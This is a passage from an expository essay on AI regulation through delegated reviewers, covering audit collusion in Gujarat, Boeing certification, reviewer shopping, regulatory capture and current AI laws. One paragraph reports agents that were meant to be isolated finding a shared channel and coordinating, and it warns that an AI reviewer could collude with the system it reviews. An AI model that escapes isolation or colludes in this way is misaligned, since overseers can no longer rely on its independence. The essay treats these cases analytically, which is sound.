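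These safeguards did not work well. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore probably didn't take all the measurements, which is the kind of failure that Bac and Kucuksenel modelled.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers chose 233 at random to follow new rules for two years, while the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

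- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditors' readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

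Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also visited a sample of plants under the old rules. Those plants' auditors didn't expect the visits. The researchers could then compare the auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
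| Gap, in percentage points | 29 | 5 |

By a rough calculation from these figures, auditors reported about 65% of violations as compliant under the old rules and about 14% under the new ones. If the reviewer in the running example behaved like the auditors under the old rules, relying on its reports would be much worse than ignoring them. If it behaved like the auditors under the new rules, its reports would be just good enough to use.

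The readings suggest that auditors made many of them up. For airborne particles, 73% of auditors' readings under the old rules were between 75% and 100% of the limit. Only 19% of the back-checks were in that range, and 59% were above the limit. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the back-checks would also have clustered just below the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported more violations under the new rules. The improvement therefore can't be explained by better auditors choosing to work under the new rules.

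The plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. This is probably because accurate reports gave plants a reason to change only where a serious penalty was likely to follow. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, more than 70% of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off a plant's utilities. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, the figure was below 10%.

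The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. Limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues had evidence that those readings were genuine. They tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, but they counted only equipment in the cost of cutting pollution.

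The researchers introduced most parts of the new rules together, so the experiment can't show which part mattered most. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this part helped. In the collusion model, random assignment and central payment prevent a plant from offering next year's contract in return for a good report. Back-checks make detection more likely, and higher pay gives the auditor more to lose. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, for example, auditors could take the higher fee and keep filing false reports.

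Two years may also be too short to see how firms would adapt. Duflo and colleagues note that the engineers doing the back-checks might eventually collude with the auditors. Pollution is unusually easy to check, since a second team can take the same reading at the same place. A regulator could rerun a safety test on a saved copy of an AI system, but the rerun wouldn't show whether the reviewer had chosen the right test. Random assignment also requires enough qualified reviewers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, while a new field may have only a few.

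### When the reviewers work for the firm

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how delegation can fail when reviewers are even closer to the firm. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft makers do much of the certification work on its behalf, and these employees often know the design far better than the agency's own staff. Flying became much safer during the decades this arrangement was in place, so it doesn't always lead to disaster.

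Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who set pilot training requirements didn't know. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that the FAA's reliance on Boeing staff created conflicts of interest, and that some of those staff had failed to pass on important safety information. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

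The FAA had formal authority over the certification, but Boeing had much of the real authority because it controlled the information. An auditor in Gujarat risked losing a client by reporting a violation, and a Boeing employee who reviewed the aircraft for the FAA depended on the company for salary and promotion. The employee could therefore feel pressure to avoid delays even without a bribe.

The Gujarat remedies would be hard to apply here, because the FAA couldn't assign outside reviewers at random if only Boeing's engineers understood the design well enough. The FAA could have back-checked more of the engineers' work, or made it harder for managers to punish them for raising problems. A US law passed in December 2020 gave the FAA more control over which company employees could act on its behalf and prohibited managers from interfering with their work.

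The Boeing case is much weaker evidence about delegation than the Gujarat experiment. There is no similar aircraft that the FAA reviewed entirely by itself for comparison, and it is unclear how many other faults Boeing's employees caught. The crashes cost Boeing billions of dollars, far more than it could have saved by hiding the problem. Some of the people involved may therefore have honestly underestimated the risk, and penalties for collusion wouldn't have corrected that mistake.

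### Regulatory markets and the search for a lenient reviewer

Some proposals would give private reviewers a much larger role in AI regulation. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that governments lack the technical ability to turn their goals into detailed requirements for AI. Industry bodies have that ability, but leaving the rules to them lets private groups make choices that elected governments should make. Clark works for Anthropic, a developer that such a system could regulate.

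Under their proposal, a government would set the outcome it wanted, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low rate of self-driving car accidents. It would license private regulators that could show they achieved this outcome, and would audit their work. Firms would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator.

The private regulators could write rules, monitor firms and penalise violations. They could also develop new tools, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions and checks how its AI systems perform. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to encourage investment in such tools, which they think the public sector is unlikely to build. A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries, so its customers wouldn't need a different regulator in each.

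However, firms would still choose and pay their regulators, as plants in Gujarat choose and pay their auditors. A firm might therefore look for the most lenient regulator, which is known as reviewer shopping. Credit ratings provide some evidence of this danger. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

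Shopping for reviewers can do harm even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose a developer can take its system to several reviewers and show the regulator only a passing result. Each reviewer's test is as accurate as before, but the reviewers make mistakes independently.

| Reviewers a developer may try | Harmless systems that get a pass | Harmful systems that get a pass | Society's payoff per system |
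|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 3.6 |
| 2 | 99% | 19% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 27% | −0.3 |

With three attempts, the reviews do more harm than good, because each extra attempt lets through more harmful systems, while few harmless ones are still wrongly failed. Registering every review in advance would prevent this, as it would with safety tests. If one reviewer passes a system and another fails it, the two results cancel out, and the risk returns to 0.3. The regulator should then reject the system unless it gets better evidence.

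Registration doesn't help if all developers go straight to the same lenient reviewer. Suppose one reviewer passes 30% of harmful systems and is otherwise as accurate as the rest. Developers would prefer it, and society would lose 1.8 per system if the regulator accepted its reports. Stricter reviewers would then lose customers unless they lowered their standards.

How well Hadfield and Clark's proposal for licensed private regulators would work depends on how well the government can audit them. For example, the government could count fraudulent transactions and withdraw a regulator's licence if the rate was too high. Competition would then favour regulators that met the target at a low cost to firms. But if the harm is a rare catastrophe, a lenient regulator could look as successful as a strict one for many years. The proposal is therefore more convincing for common, measurable harms than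 for the most extreme risks from AI.

A government could learn more by testing the reviewers. Duflo and colleagues describe a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which the principal secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could similarly give reviewers systems with planted faults. Out of 50 such systems, a reviewer with the standard test would pass about 5, while the lenient reviewer would pass about 15. This would work only if the planted faults resembled real ones and the reviewers couldn't tell which systems were tests.

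The regulator could also change how reviewers get paid. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement to have credit rating agencies paid up front, which made it harder for a client to withhold the fee after a bad rating. A 2002 US law placed the auditors of public companies under a separate oversight body. Three former heads of the US securities regulator also supported mandatory rotation of auditors, but the law didn't include it. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

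Rotation gives each reviewer less time to understand a complicated firm. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when learning a client's accounts is expensive. By Tirole's reasoning, a longer assignment also makes it easier for the reviewer and the firm to develop a cosy relationship. The same trade-off applies to evaluators who work inside an AI developer. More frequent back-checks would make longer assignments safer.

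Random assignment would also remove some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, since reviewers would no longer have to attract customers. The regulator could restore part of it by assigning more work to reviewers whose reports matched the back-checks, so that they would compete on accuracy instead of leniency. Hadfield and Clark want governments to set rules that protect both competition and the integrity of regulation, and they accept that regulatory markets won't suit every case.

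### When an AI reviewer may overrule a decision

An AI system could also act as the reviewer, which might save time and money. But a reviewer that can overturn decisions may replace good ones as well as bad ones. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) tested how much power such a reviewer should have.

In the experiment, an AI reviewer saw a proposal to choose one of seven options. The choice had to meet a fixed requirement, such as protecting one group from an outcome too far from what it wanted. Among the options that met the requirement, the best was the one with the greatest overall benefit. Ali compared two rules for using the same review:

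- **Broad override:** the reviewer's recommendation replaces the proposal.
- **Evidence gate:** the recommendation replaces the proposal only if the reviewer correctly shows that the proposal breaks the requirement and that the recommendation meets it. A program checks this against the data.

The reviewers were two openly available language models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. There were 96 tasks involving policy choices and 96 involving groups of public projects with a budget and a minimum level of coverage for a protected group. Ali gave each reviewer three versions of every task, one where the proposal was already the best option, one where it broke the requirement, and one where it met the requirement but could be improved.

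The results below show how the evidence gate changed the percentage of cases that ended with the best option, compared with broad override.

| Task and reviewer | Proposal already best | Proposal breaks the requirement | Proposal meets it but could be better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, Qwen | +88.5 points | 0 | −2.1 |
| Policy, Mistral | +88.5 points | 0 | −6.3 |
| Projects, Qwen | +59.4 points | −2.1 | −51.0 |
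| Projects, Mistral | +40.6 points | 0 | −87.5 |

On the policy tasks, both models recommended replacing 85 of the 96 best proposals with something worse, and the gate blocked all these changes. But on the project tasks, the reviewers were good at improving proposals that already met the requirement, and the gate blocked those improvements too.

These effects are in the expected direction. The gate never lets a reviewer change a proposal that meets the requirement, which stops the reviewer from either spoiling the best option or improving a merely acceptable one. The experiment estimates how often reviewers would do each without the gate. With Qwen, the gate gave better results on the project tasks only if more than 46% of the proposals that met the requirement were already the best option. With Mistral, the threshold was 68%. On the policy tasks, the thresholds were only about 2% for Qwen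 and 7% for Mistral.

When the models wrote their own policy proposals, few were the best option. The gate raised Qwen's success rate by 6.3 percentage points and lowered Mistral's by 2.1, though the second difference could be due to chance. A designer choosing a rule would therefore need to know how good the original decisions usually are, as well as how good the reviewer is. A designer who cared much more about avoiding violations than about finding the best option would have a stronger reason to use the gate.

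Ali also tried asking the reviewer to choose explicitly between keeping the proposal, replacing it and passing the decision to someone else. Qwen kept all 48 of the best proposals, but also 19 of the 48 that broke the requirement. Mistral replaced all 48 of the best proposals. Neither model ever passed a decision to someone else. Giving a reviewer the option to hand off a decision therefore does not ensure that it will do so when it should.

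These results come from small models choosing from short lists, and a stronger model might make far fewer mistakes. The program could also look up the right answer, while a regulator deciding whether an AI system can be released usually can't. An evidence gate would be easiest to use for clear requirements, such as a spending limit or a ban on access to certain data. If the requirement left out an important harm, the gate would stop the reviewer from acting on that harm.

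In part of the experiment, the same model wrote and reviewed the proposals, so it could make the same mistake twice. The reviewers had nothing to gain from hiding a fault, but other AI reviewers might. Ali cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a shared communication channel, and some risked failing their own tasks to help with joint projects. If an AI reviewer could communicate with the system it was reviewing, a regulator would have to guard against collusion as well as repeated mistakes.

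## When the regulator's own preferences differ from society's

In most of the arrangements discussed so far, the regulator wanted what society wants and lacked only information, staff or the ability to commit to a policy. But a regulator's officials also have careers and reputations to protect, and they answer to politicians with their own interests, so their preferences can differ from society's. Some regulators come to favor the industry they oversee, which is called regulatory capture. Others fear blame so much that they block products the public would want.

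### What a biased standard costs

Suppose the regulator can assess each system's risk accurately, and the assessed risk is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.4. Release is still worth 10 − 100p to society. If the regulator approves every system with a risk below t, it approves a share 2.5t of them, and their average risk is t/2. Society's average payoff per case is therefore

2.5t × (10 − 50t) = 25t − 125t².

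| Approval threshold | A regulator that would choose it | Share approved | Society's payoff per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bans everything | 0% | 0 |
| 0.05 | Counts harm twice | 12.5% | 0.94 |
| 0.10 | Weighs benefit and harm as society does | 25% | 1.25 |
| 0.15 | Counts benefit one and a half times | 37.5% | 0.94 |
| 0.20 | Counts benefit twice | 50% | 0 |
| 0.40 | Approves everything | 100% | −10 |

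A small bias does little damage. Moving the threshold by 0.05 in either direction reduces society's welfare by about 0.31 per case, while moving it by 0.1 does four times as much harm. A regulator that counts the benefit twice leaves society no better off than a total ban would, even though it rejects half of all systems and may look strict.

With these numbers, leniency is the more dangerous bias. An over-cautious regulator can at worst ban everything, a loss to society of 1.25 per case, while approving everything leads to a loss of 11.25. The comparison reverses if the product is valuable enough. If release brought a benefit of 30 instead of 10, society would want a threshold of 0.3, and the loss would be 11.25 from a ban and only 1.25 from approving everything.

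Officials have some reason to be too cautious. When an approved product kills people, the public can usually find out who approved it, but people who would have benefited from a blocked product seldom learn what they missed.

### Why an industry may want regulation

Stigler (1971) argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. People have associated him with the idea of "regulatory capture" ever since, although he never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in their chapter on the article.

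Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash subsidies, limits on new rivals, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. Established firms often prefer limiting new rivals to receiving cash, because cash would attract newcomers who would take a share of it. By his account, American quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year, though a subsidy of $2.5 billion would have pleased the refiners just as much.

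Voters put up with this because the cost is spread across so many people. In a country of about 200 million, $5 billion comes to $25 each, which is too little to make it worth learning how oil quotas work. Each refiner has far more at stake. Stigler thought that informed voters would have rejected the quotas in a direct vote, but voters can't decide every issue themselves and have to leave most to representatives.

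Stigler's main statistical evidence concerned trucks, which were taking freight from the railways in the early 1930s. Every American state limited their size and weight. Trucks competed best over short distances, so he expected railways to press hardest for low limits in states where rail hauls were short. Across 48 states, each extra 100 miles in the average rail haul was associated with a weight limit about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks. Limits were also higher in states with more trucks on farms and better roads.

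This fits his theory, but one would also expect the link with roads if the regulator simply wanted to protect them. The three factors together explained half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A rule in Texas and Louisiana is stronger evidence because it is hard to explain by road damage. Trucks that served only one railway station could carry 14,000 pounds, but the limit was 7,000 for those that served two or more and so competed with the railway.

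Neither case shows that regulation usually serves the industry. An essay in ProMarket, published fifty years after Stigler's article, puts overclaiming first among the article's five main weaknesses.

Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) gave the theory a more moderate form. His regulator wants political support from both producers and consumers. Cutting the price slightly below the level that maximises an industry's profit costs the industry almost nothing but clearly benefits its customers, so the regulator never gives the industry everything it asks for. In the running example, a regulator that added the developer's payoff to society's, and so counted it twice, would approve systems with a risk of up to 0.19. That limit is nearly double the one society wants, but still stricter than the developer would like, since the developer wants to release every system.

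Capture can also make a regulator too strict. A developer whose system is already on the market gains if the regulator holds newcomers to a threshold of 0.05 instead of 0.1, which would halve the number approved. Rules that protect the public may unintentionally have a similar effect. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Peltzman's later view that large firms can bear the cost of proving that a drug is safe and effective much better than small ones can, and that the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to exit.

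### How an agency can hide evidence

Stigler and Peltzman explained why groups want to influence a regulator, but not how a regulator gets away with favouring one. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, attribute this to hidden information. A legislature relies on an agency to learn about a firm, and the agency can hide what it finds to please an interest group, much as an auditor can report a failed system as a pass.

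Suppose a government needs a firm to run an essential service. The service costs the firm either 6 or 10, and only the firm knows which, although the government can check afterwards what the firm spent. To be sure of getting the service, the government offers a fixed price of 10, so a firm that needs only 6 keeps 4. A regulatory agency sometimes finds proof that 6 is enough, and the government then pays only 6. The firm would pay up to 4 to keep this proof hidden.

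The government could reward the agency for producing evidence, or it could reduce what the firm gains when evidence is hidden. Suppose the government pays 5 plus half of what the firm spends. A firm that needs 10 still breaks even. A firm that needs 6 receives 8 and keeps 2, so it has half as much to gain from a friendly agency. But it also keeps only half of any saving it makes, so it would turn down an improvement that cost it 0.7 and saved 1. Economists call such a contract low-powered. Laffont and Tirole found that the threat of capture by producers leads to low-powered contracts, and that the general response to capture is to reduce what interest groups have at stake.

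Laffont and Tirole also found that a group has more power when it wants inefficient regulation, meaning regulation that leaves the legislature knowing less about the firm. In the example, the firm wants the proof hidden, and without it the legislature can't tell that anything is wrong. Customers want the proof published, but so does the legislature, which can reward the agency for publishing it. In a working-paper version, *The politics of government decision-making*, they contrasted this with the view that regulation simply goes to the group willing to pay the most for it.

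The same reasoning applies to approving AI systems. A developer whose system has failed the independent test still gains about 6 from release. If outsiders have a 0.2 probability of discovering a corrupt approval, an official must stand to lose about 30 to refuse a favour of that size. If the state taxed away half the benefit of every release, the developer would gain only about 1, and a potential loss of about 5 would be enough. The tax would also give developers less reason to build useful systems.

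Liability for harm can have the same effect without taxing harmless systems. If a court would make the developer pay 60 in half of all harmful cases, the developer would expect to lose about 18 by releasing the failed system, so it would gain nothing from a corrupt approval. This works only if the courts are harder to influence than the regulator.

### Favours, jobs, information and outlook

An industry can influence officials without bribing them. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) included donations and gifts in their study of American AI policy but left out bribes, which they considered less relevant there. A later job in the industry can serve as a delayed payment without either side having to mention it.

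Several studies have looked for the effects of this "revolving door" between government and industry. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, followed lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the revenue these lobbyists brought in fell by 24%. Their skills and knowledge hadn't changed when the senator left, so clients must have been paying partly for access. The study doesn't show what the clients got in return.

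Career prospects can also make officials tougher. A lawyer who wins difficult cases against banks has skills that a bank's defence firm would pay for. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the US securities regulator who later joined firms that defend its targets had, on average, pursued their cases harder. A job offer is probably more corrupting when the employer wants the official's goodwill than when it wants their skill.

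A regulator can depend on an industry for information without favouring it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know they lack expertise ask those who have it, and in technology these are often the dominant companies. Even an honest regulator can do badly this way. In the earlier example where the developer designed the test, the regulator drew the right conclusion from every result, but society still gained nothing.

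Officials may also come to share the industry's views because they trained at the same universities as the people they regulate, move in the same social circles or admire them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture need not involve corruption. A regulator that came to agree with developers who put every risk at a third of society's estimate would, in good faith, approve systems whose risk society puts at up to 0.3. Society would lose 3.75 per case, far more than from a regulator that counted the benefit twice.

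### When learning looks like capture

Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, showed that a neutral regulator might approve large firms' products more quickly even if those firms have not captured it. In his model, an agency like the FDA wants to protect its reputation for safety and responds to pressure from patients. It updates its estimate of a drug's danger as test results come in, and approves the drug once the estimate falls low enough. The agency treats approval as irreversible because a later recall would not repair its reputation, so it has a reason to wait when it is uncertain.

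The agency is less uncertain about firms it knows. In the model, each firm has its own tendency to make safer or more dangerous products. The agency's uncertainty about this tendency, measured as a variance, starts at 1 and falls to 1/(1 + M) after the agency has approved M of the firm's products, so it is 1/10 after nine approvals.

Suppose two developers each submit a system with an estimated risk of 0.08. The regulator knows one of them well and is sure of the estimate, so it approves that system at once, which is worth 2 to society. The other developer is new, and its system's risk is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.14. Further review would reveal which, but the delay would reduce the value to society by 1. The regulator would then approve the system only if its risk were 0.02, in which case approval would be worth 8. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3, compared with 2 for immediate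 approval, so even a regulator with no bias against the new developer would make it wait.

The well-known developer could have a worse record and still be approved sooner. If its risk were known to be 0.09, the regulator would approve its system immediately while the newcomer, whose risk averages 0.08, waited. Carpenter found that this can happen when approval comes early enough or the record isn't too bad.

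Firms that enter a market first have another advantage. Carpenter assumed that patients stop pressing the agency once they have a drug that works for them. If the first drug for a disease cures 60% of patients, a second drug that cures 90% can help at most 36% of the original group (90% of the remaining 40%). Unless the agency expects the better drug to arrive soon, it has more reason to approve the first one quickly. Large firms benefit most because they can afford to enter new markets early.

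Carpenter suggested several ways to tell the explanations apart:

- If familiarity is the cause, the advantage of large firms should shrink or disappear among firms with the same number of past submissions.
- A firm's safety record should strongly affect its treatment. Capture theory doesn't predict this.
- The advantage of entering first should depend on how well patients have organised, and not on how well producers have.

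He cited Olson's finding that the FDA was faster with firms that had submitted more applications. This supports his model but doesn't rule out capture, because a firm that applies often also gets to know the officials. Comparing harm after approval wouldn't show whether the regulator was captured either. In the example, a neutral regulator approves systems with a risk of 0.08 from the developer it knows and 0.02 from the one it doesn't, so the known developer's products would cause more harm even without capture.

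Comparing officials within one agency is more informative because it holds the agency's knowledge of a firm roughly constant. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Learning about a firm's quality could not easily explain this, but another possible explanation is that firms prefer to hire examiners who already liked their work.

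Capture and learning can also operate together. In Carpenter's model, political influence increases the advantage of entering first. An agency fully protected from political pressure would still favour the firms it knew best, so insulating a regulator would not by itself put small firms on an equal footing. According to Wallach's review of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), its editors, Carpenter and Moss, noted that most claims of capture come without any rigorous attempt to prove them.

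### Industry influence over AI policy

Wei and colleagues looked for signs of capture in American policy on general-purpose AI. They define capture as industry influence that results in policy against the public interest. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with experts from government, research and civil society, and asked how the industry was influencing policy.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
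|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Managing the information that policymakers receive | 9 |
| Policymakers' regard for the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most of these channels work by shaping what regulators know and how they think. The industry may rely on these channels most, or outsiders may rarely see others, such as the promise of a job. Wei and colleagues contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, and they gave interviewees a list of channels to choose from. The counts therefore indicate which channels concerned outside experts, but they are a poor measure of how much each channel changed policy.

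Most interviewees did not believe that industry had already captured American AI policy. Stigler thought established firms would seek strict rules to keep out rivals, but most interviewees worried mainly about weak rules or none. Wei and colleagues noted that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. These figures indicate how much effort companies put into lobbying but don't measure its effect on policy.

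*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by the research group AIAL, catalogues the ways large AI companies shape public debate and regulation. It calls for binding rules on contact between government and industry, like those campaigners have sought for tobacco, drugs and oil. Evidence of influence doesn't by itself establish capture under Wei and colleagues' definition, which also requires that the resulting policy harm the public. People disagree about what the public interest requires. The experts in the interview study named 14 goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in more than half of the interviews.

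Other groups may also seek protection. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, media companies, and people in education, health care and finance. A regulator that gave in to these groups might ban useful systems and cite safety as the reason.

### Which remedies help

Requiring approval from more than one regulator is one way to make capture harder. Suppose two regulators each run their own version of the independent test from the earlier examples, and 30% of systems are again harmful.

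| Arrangement | Payoff per system if all regulators are honest | If one approves everything | If one blocks everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single regulator | 3.6 | −20 | 0 |
| Two regulators, both must approve | 5.4 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Two regulators, either may approve | 1.8 | −20 | 3.6 |

Requiring both agencies to approve protects society well against a regulator that has become too lenient, but gives no protection against one that blocks newcomers to please established firms. Letting either agency approve has the opposite strengths, but it does badly even when both are honest. The figures leave out the cost of the second test and are based on the assumption that the agencies don't make the same mistakes, which they could easily do if they rely on the same industry data.

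Several regulators can also punish too harshly in total if each ignores the others' sanctions. A fine of 190 was right when courts traced half of all harm. If two agencies each imposed that fine for the same harm, the developer would hold back every system with a risk above about 0.05.

Making the regulator publish its reasons helps outsiders spot favours. If the threshold is 0.1, an official who wants to approve a system with a risk of 0.15 has to misstate the risk in public. But outsiders can check the reasons only as far as they can see the evidence, which may contain trade secrets or instructions for doing harm. Publication also does little about a shared outlook, because an official who honestly underestimates the risk will publish sincere and well-argued reasons.

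Judicial review lets a court overturn decisions that the evidence doesn't support. Its effect on the standard depends on who can afford to sue. Suppose every rejection leads to a lawsuit that lowers the regulator's payoff by 5 in time and trouble. The regulator will then approve systems with a risk of up to 0.15 to stay out of court. If opponents of the technology sue over every approval instead, the threshold falls to 0.05. Either way, society's payoff drops from 1.25 to 0.94 before counting any legal costs. Procedures also take time. Stigler cited an estimate that federal reviews, including the delays they caused, had raised the price of natural gas sold between states by 5 to 6%.

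Cooling-off periods stop officials from joining the industry for a year or two after they leave the regulator. If an industry job would pay an official extra for ten years, a two-year ban removes only a fifth of the gain, provided the offer is still open when the ban ends. The ban may do more to reduce the value of the official's contacts at the agency, since former colleagues also move on. It could also discourage experts from joining the regulator, which would make the agency more dependent on industry information. Where future employers reward skill, as deHaan and colleagues found, the ban would weaken officials' incentive to show that skill in their work at the regulator.

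Consumer advocates can look for evidence an agency is hiding. If a publicly funded advocate has a 30% chance of finding proof that an official ignored a failed test, the chance of discovery rises from 20% to 44%, and the stake needed to make the official refuse a favour falls from 30 to about 14. But the advocate must represent the right people. Carpenter describes how AIDS patients pressed the FDA for faster approval. They had good reason to want it, because both the risks and the benefits were theirs. The users of an AI system may also want it soon, even if most of the harm would fall on others, who would need a separate advocate.

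Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, funded independently of the industry. This would be slow and expensive, but it is one of the few remedies for dependence on industry information.

If pressure from industry is hard to remove, a government can compensate by appointing a regulator who is stricter than the public. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, made a similar argument for appointing central bankers who dislike inflation more than society does. Suppose pressure raises an official's threshold by either 0 or 0.1, with even odds. An official who shares society's preferences ends up at 0.1 or 0.2, for an average payoff of about 0.63. A stricter official, whose own threshold is 0.05, ends up at 0.05 or 0.15, for a payoff of 0.94 either way.

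Henry and Ottaviani also found cases where society gains from a tougher evaluator, though for a different reason. But a tough official may be strict for the wrong cause, or the pressure may fade, and politicians who are close to the industry won't appoint one.

### National regulators and harm abroad

A regulator can serve its own public faithfully and still make decisions that are bad for the world. Lian and Schaab (2026) study national regulators that compete and ignore harm abroad. In the running example, suppose the developer and its profit are in one country, and the harm of 95 to other people falls evenly on the world population. If the country has half the world's people, it bears 5 + 47.5 = 52.5 of the harm and approves any system with a risk below 0.19. If it has a fifth, it bears 24 and approves any system with a risk below about 0.42. When risks are spread between 0 and 0.4, the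 smaller country therefore approves every system, and the world loses 10 per case on average.

Competition makes this worse if the developer can move. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "regulatory arbitrage" for firms relocating to avoid stricter rules. Suppose two countries each have half the world's people, and a system has a risk of 0.3. If both countries would approve it, the developer is equally likely to choose either. Each cell gives the expected payoff to country A, then to country B.

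| | B refuses | B approves |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 0, 0 | −14.25, −5.75 |
| A approves | −5.75, −14.25 | −10, −10 |

If country B refuses to approve the system, country A does best to refuse too. But if A expects B to approve it, A will prefer to approve it as well, because the harm will reach its people anyway and it would rather have the profit. Both countries could therefore end up approving a system that neither wants to exist. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes something like this in AI policy, where Washington and Beijing both endorse responsible AI but the idea of an arms race leads them to defer or dilute constraints. This is a legal argument about motives, and a government might hold back from regulating for other reasons, such as doubt about whether the rules would work.

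In this example, an agreement to refuse would hold without penalties if each country could see what the other was doing. Agreements to refuse smaller risks are harder to keep. At a risk of 0.15, the world loses 5 from release, but the country that hosts the developer gains about 2, so it would be tempted to approve the system even if the other refused. To hold both countries to the world's threshold of 0.1, the agreement would need a penalty for approving anything between 0.1 and 0.19, or a payment for refusing.

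The race to approve is much weaker when harm stays where people use the product. A country can then protect itself by keeping the product out, and a developer has to meet a large market's standard to sell there, wherever the developer is based. A harmful medicine fits this description better than an AI system that helps someone release a pathogen.

Coordination also has drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists slow negotiations, less national control and fewer chances to experiment with different rules. A single world regulator would be a single target for capture, and if it approved everything, no other regulator could refuse.

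## How current rules for advanced AI combine these instruments

As of October 2026, none of the main European or American rules requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a general-purpose AI model, so the developer still decides whether to release it. The rules mainly cover what the developer must publish and report. They also include some independent review, and fines outside Europe are small.

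Of the current rules, the EU AI Act gives a regulator the most power. Developers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, fine the developer, or order it to restrict or withdraw the model. This arrangement is close to what Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani call withdrawal regulation, where the firm decides on release and the regulator can reverse it. The act also requires an assessment before deployment for AI in high-risk uses, such as hiring. But the EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

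In the United States, most binding rules come from the states. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, after similar laws in California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as using the same core template. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the main difference is that Illinois also requires an annual independent audit.

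The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, they must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified model. They can publish these on the day of release, so nobody outside the company has to see the evidence beforehand.

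From 2027, a large developer also needs a current disclosure statement on file with the state before it can operate a frontier model in Illinois. The act requires only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the state doesn't judge whether the model is safe, so the requirement resembles a licence only in form.

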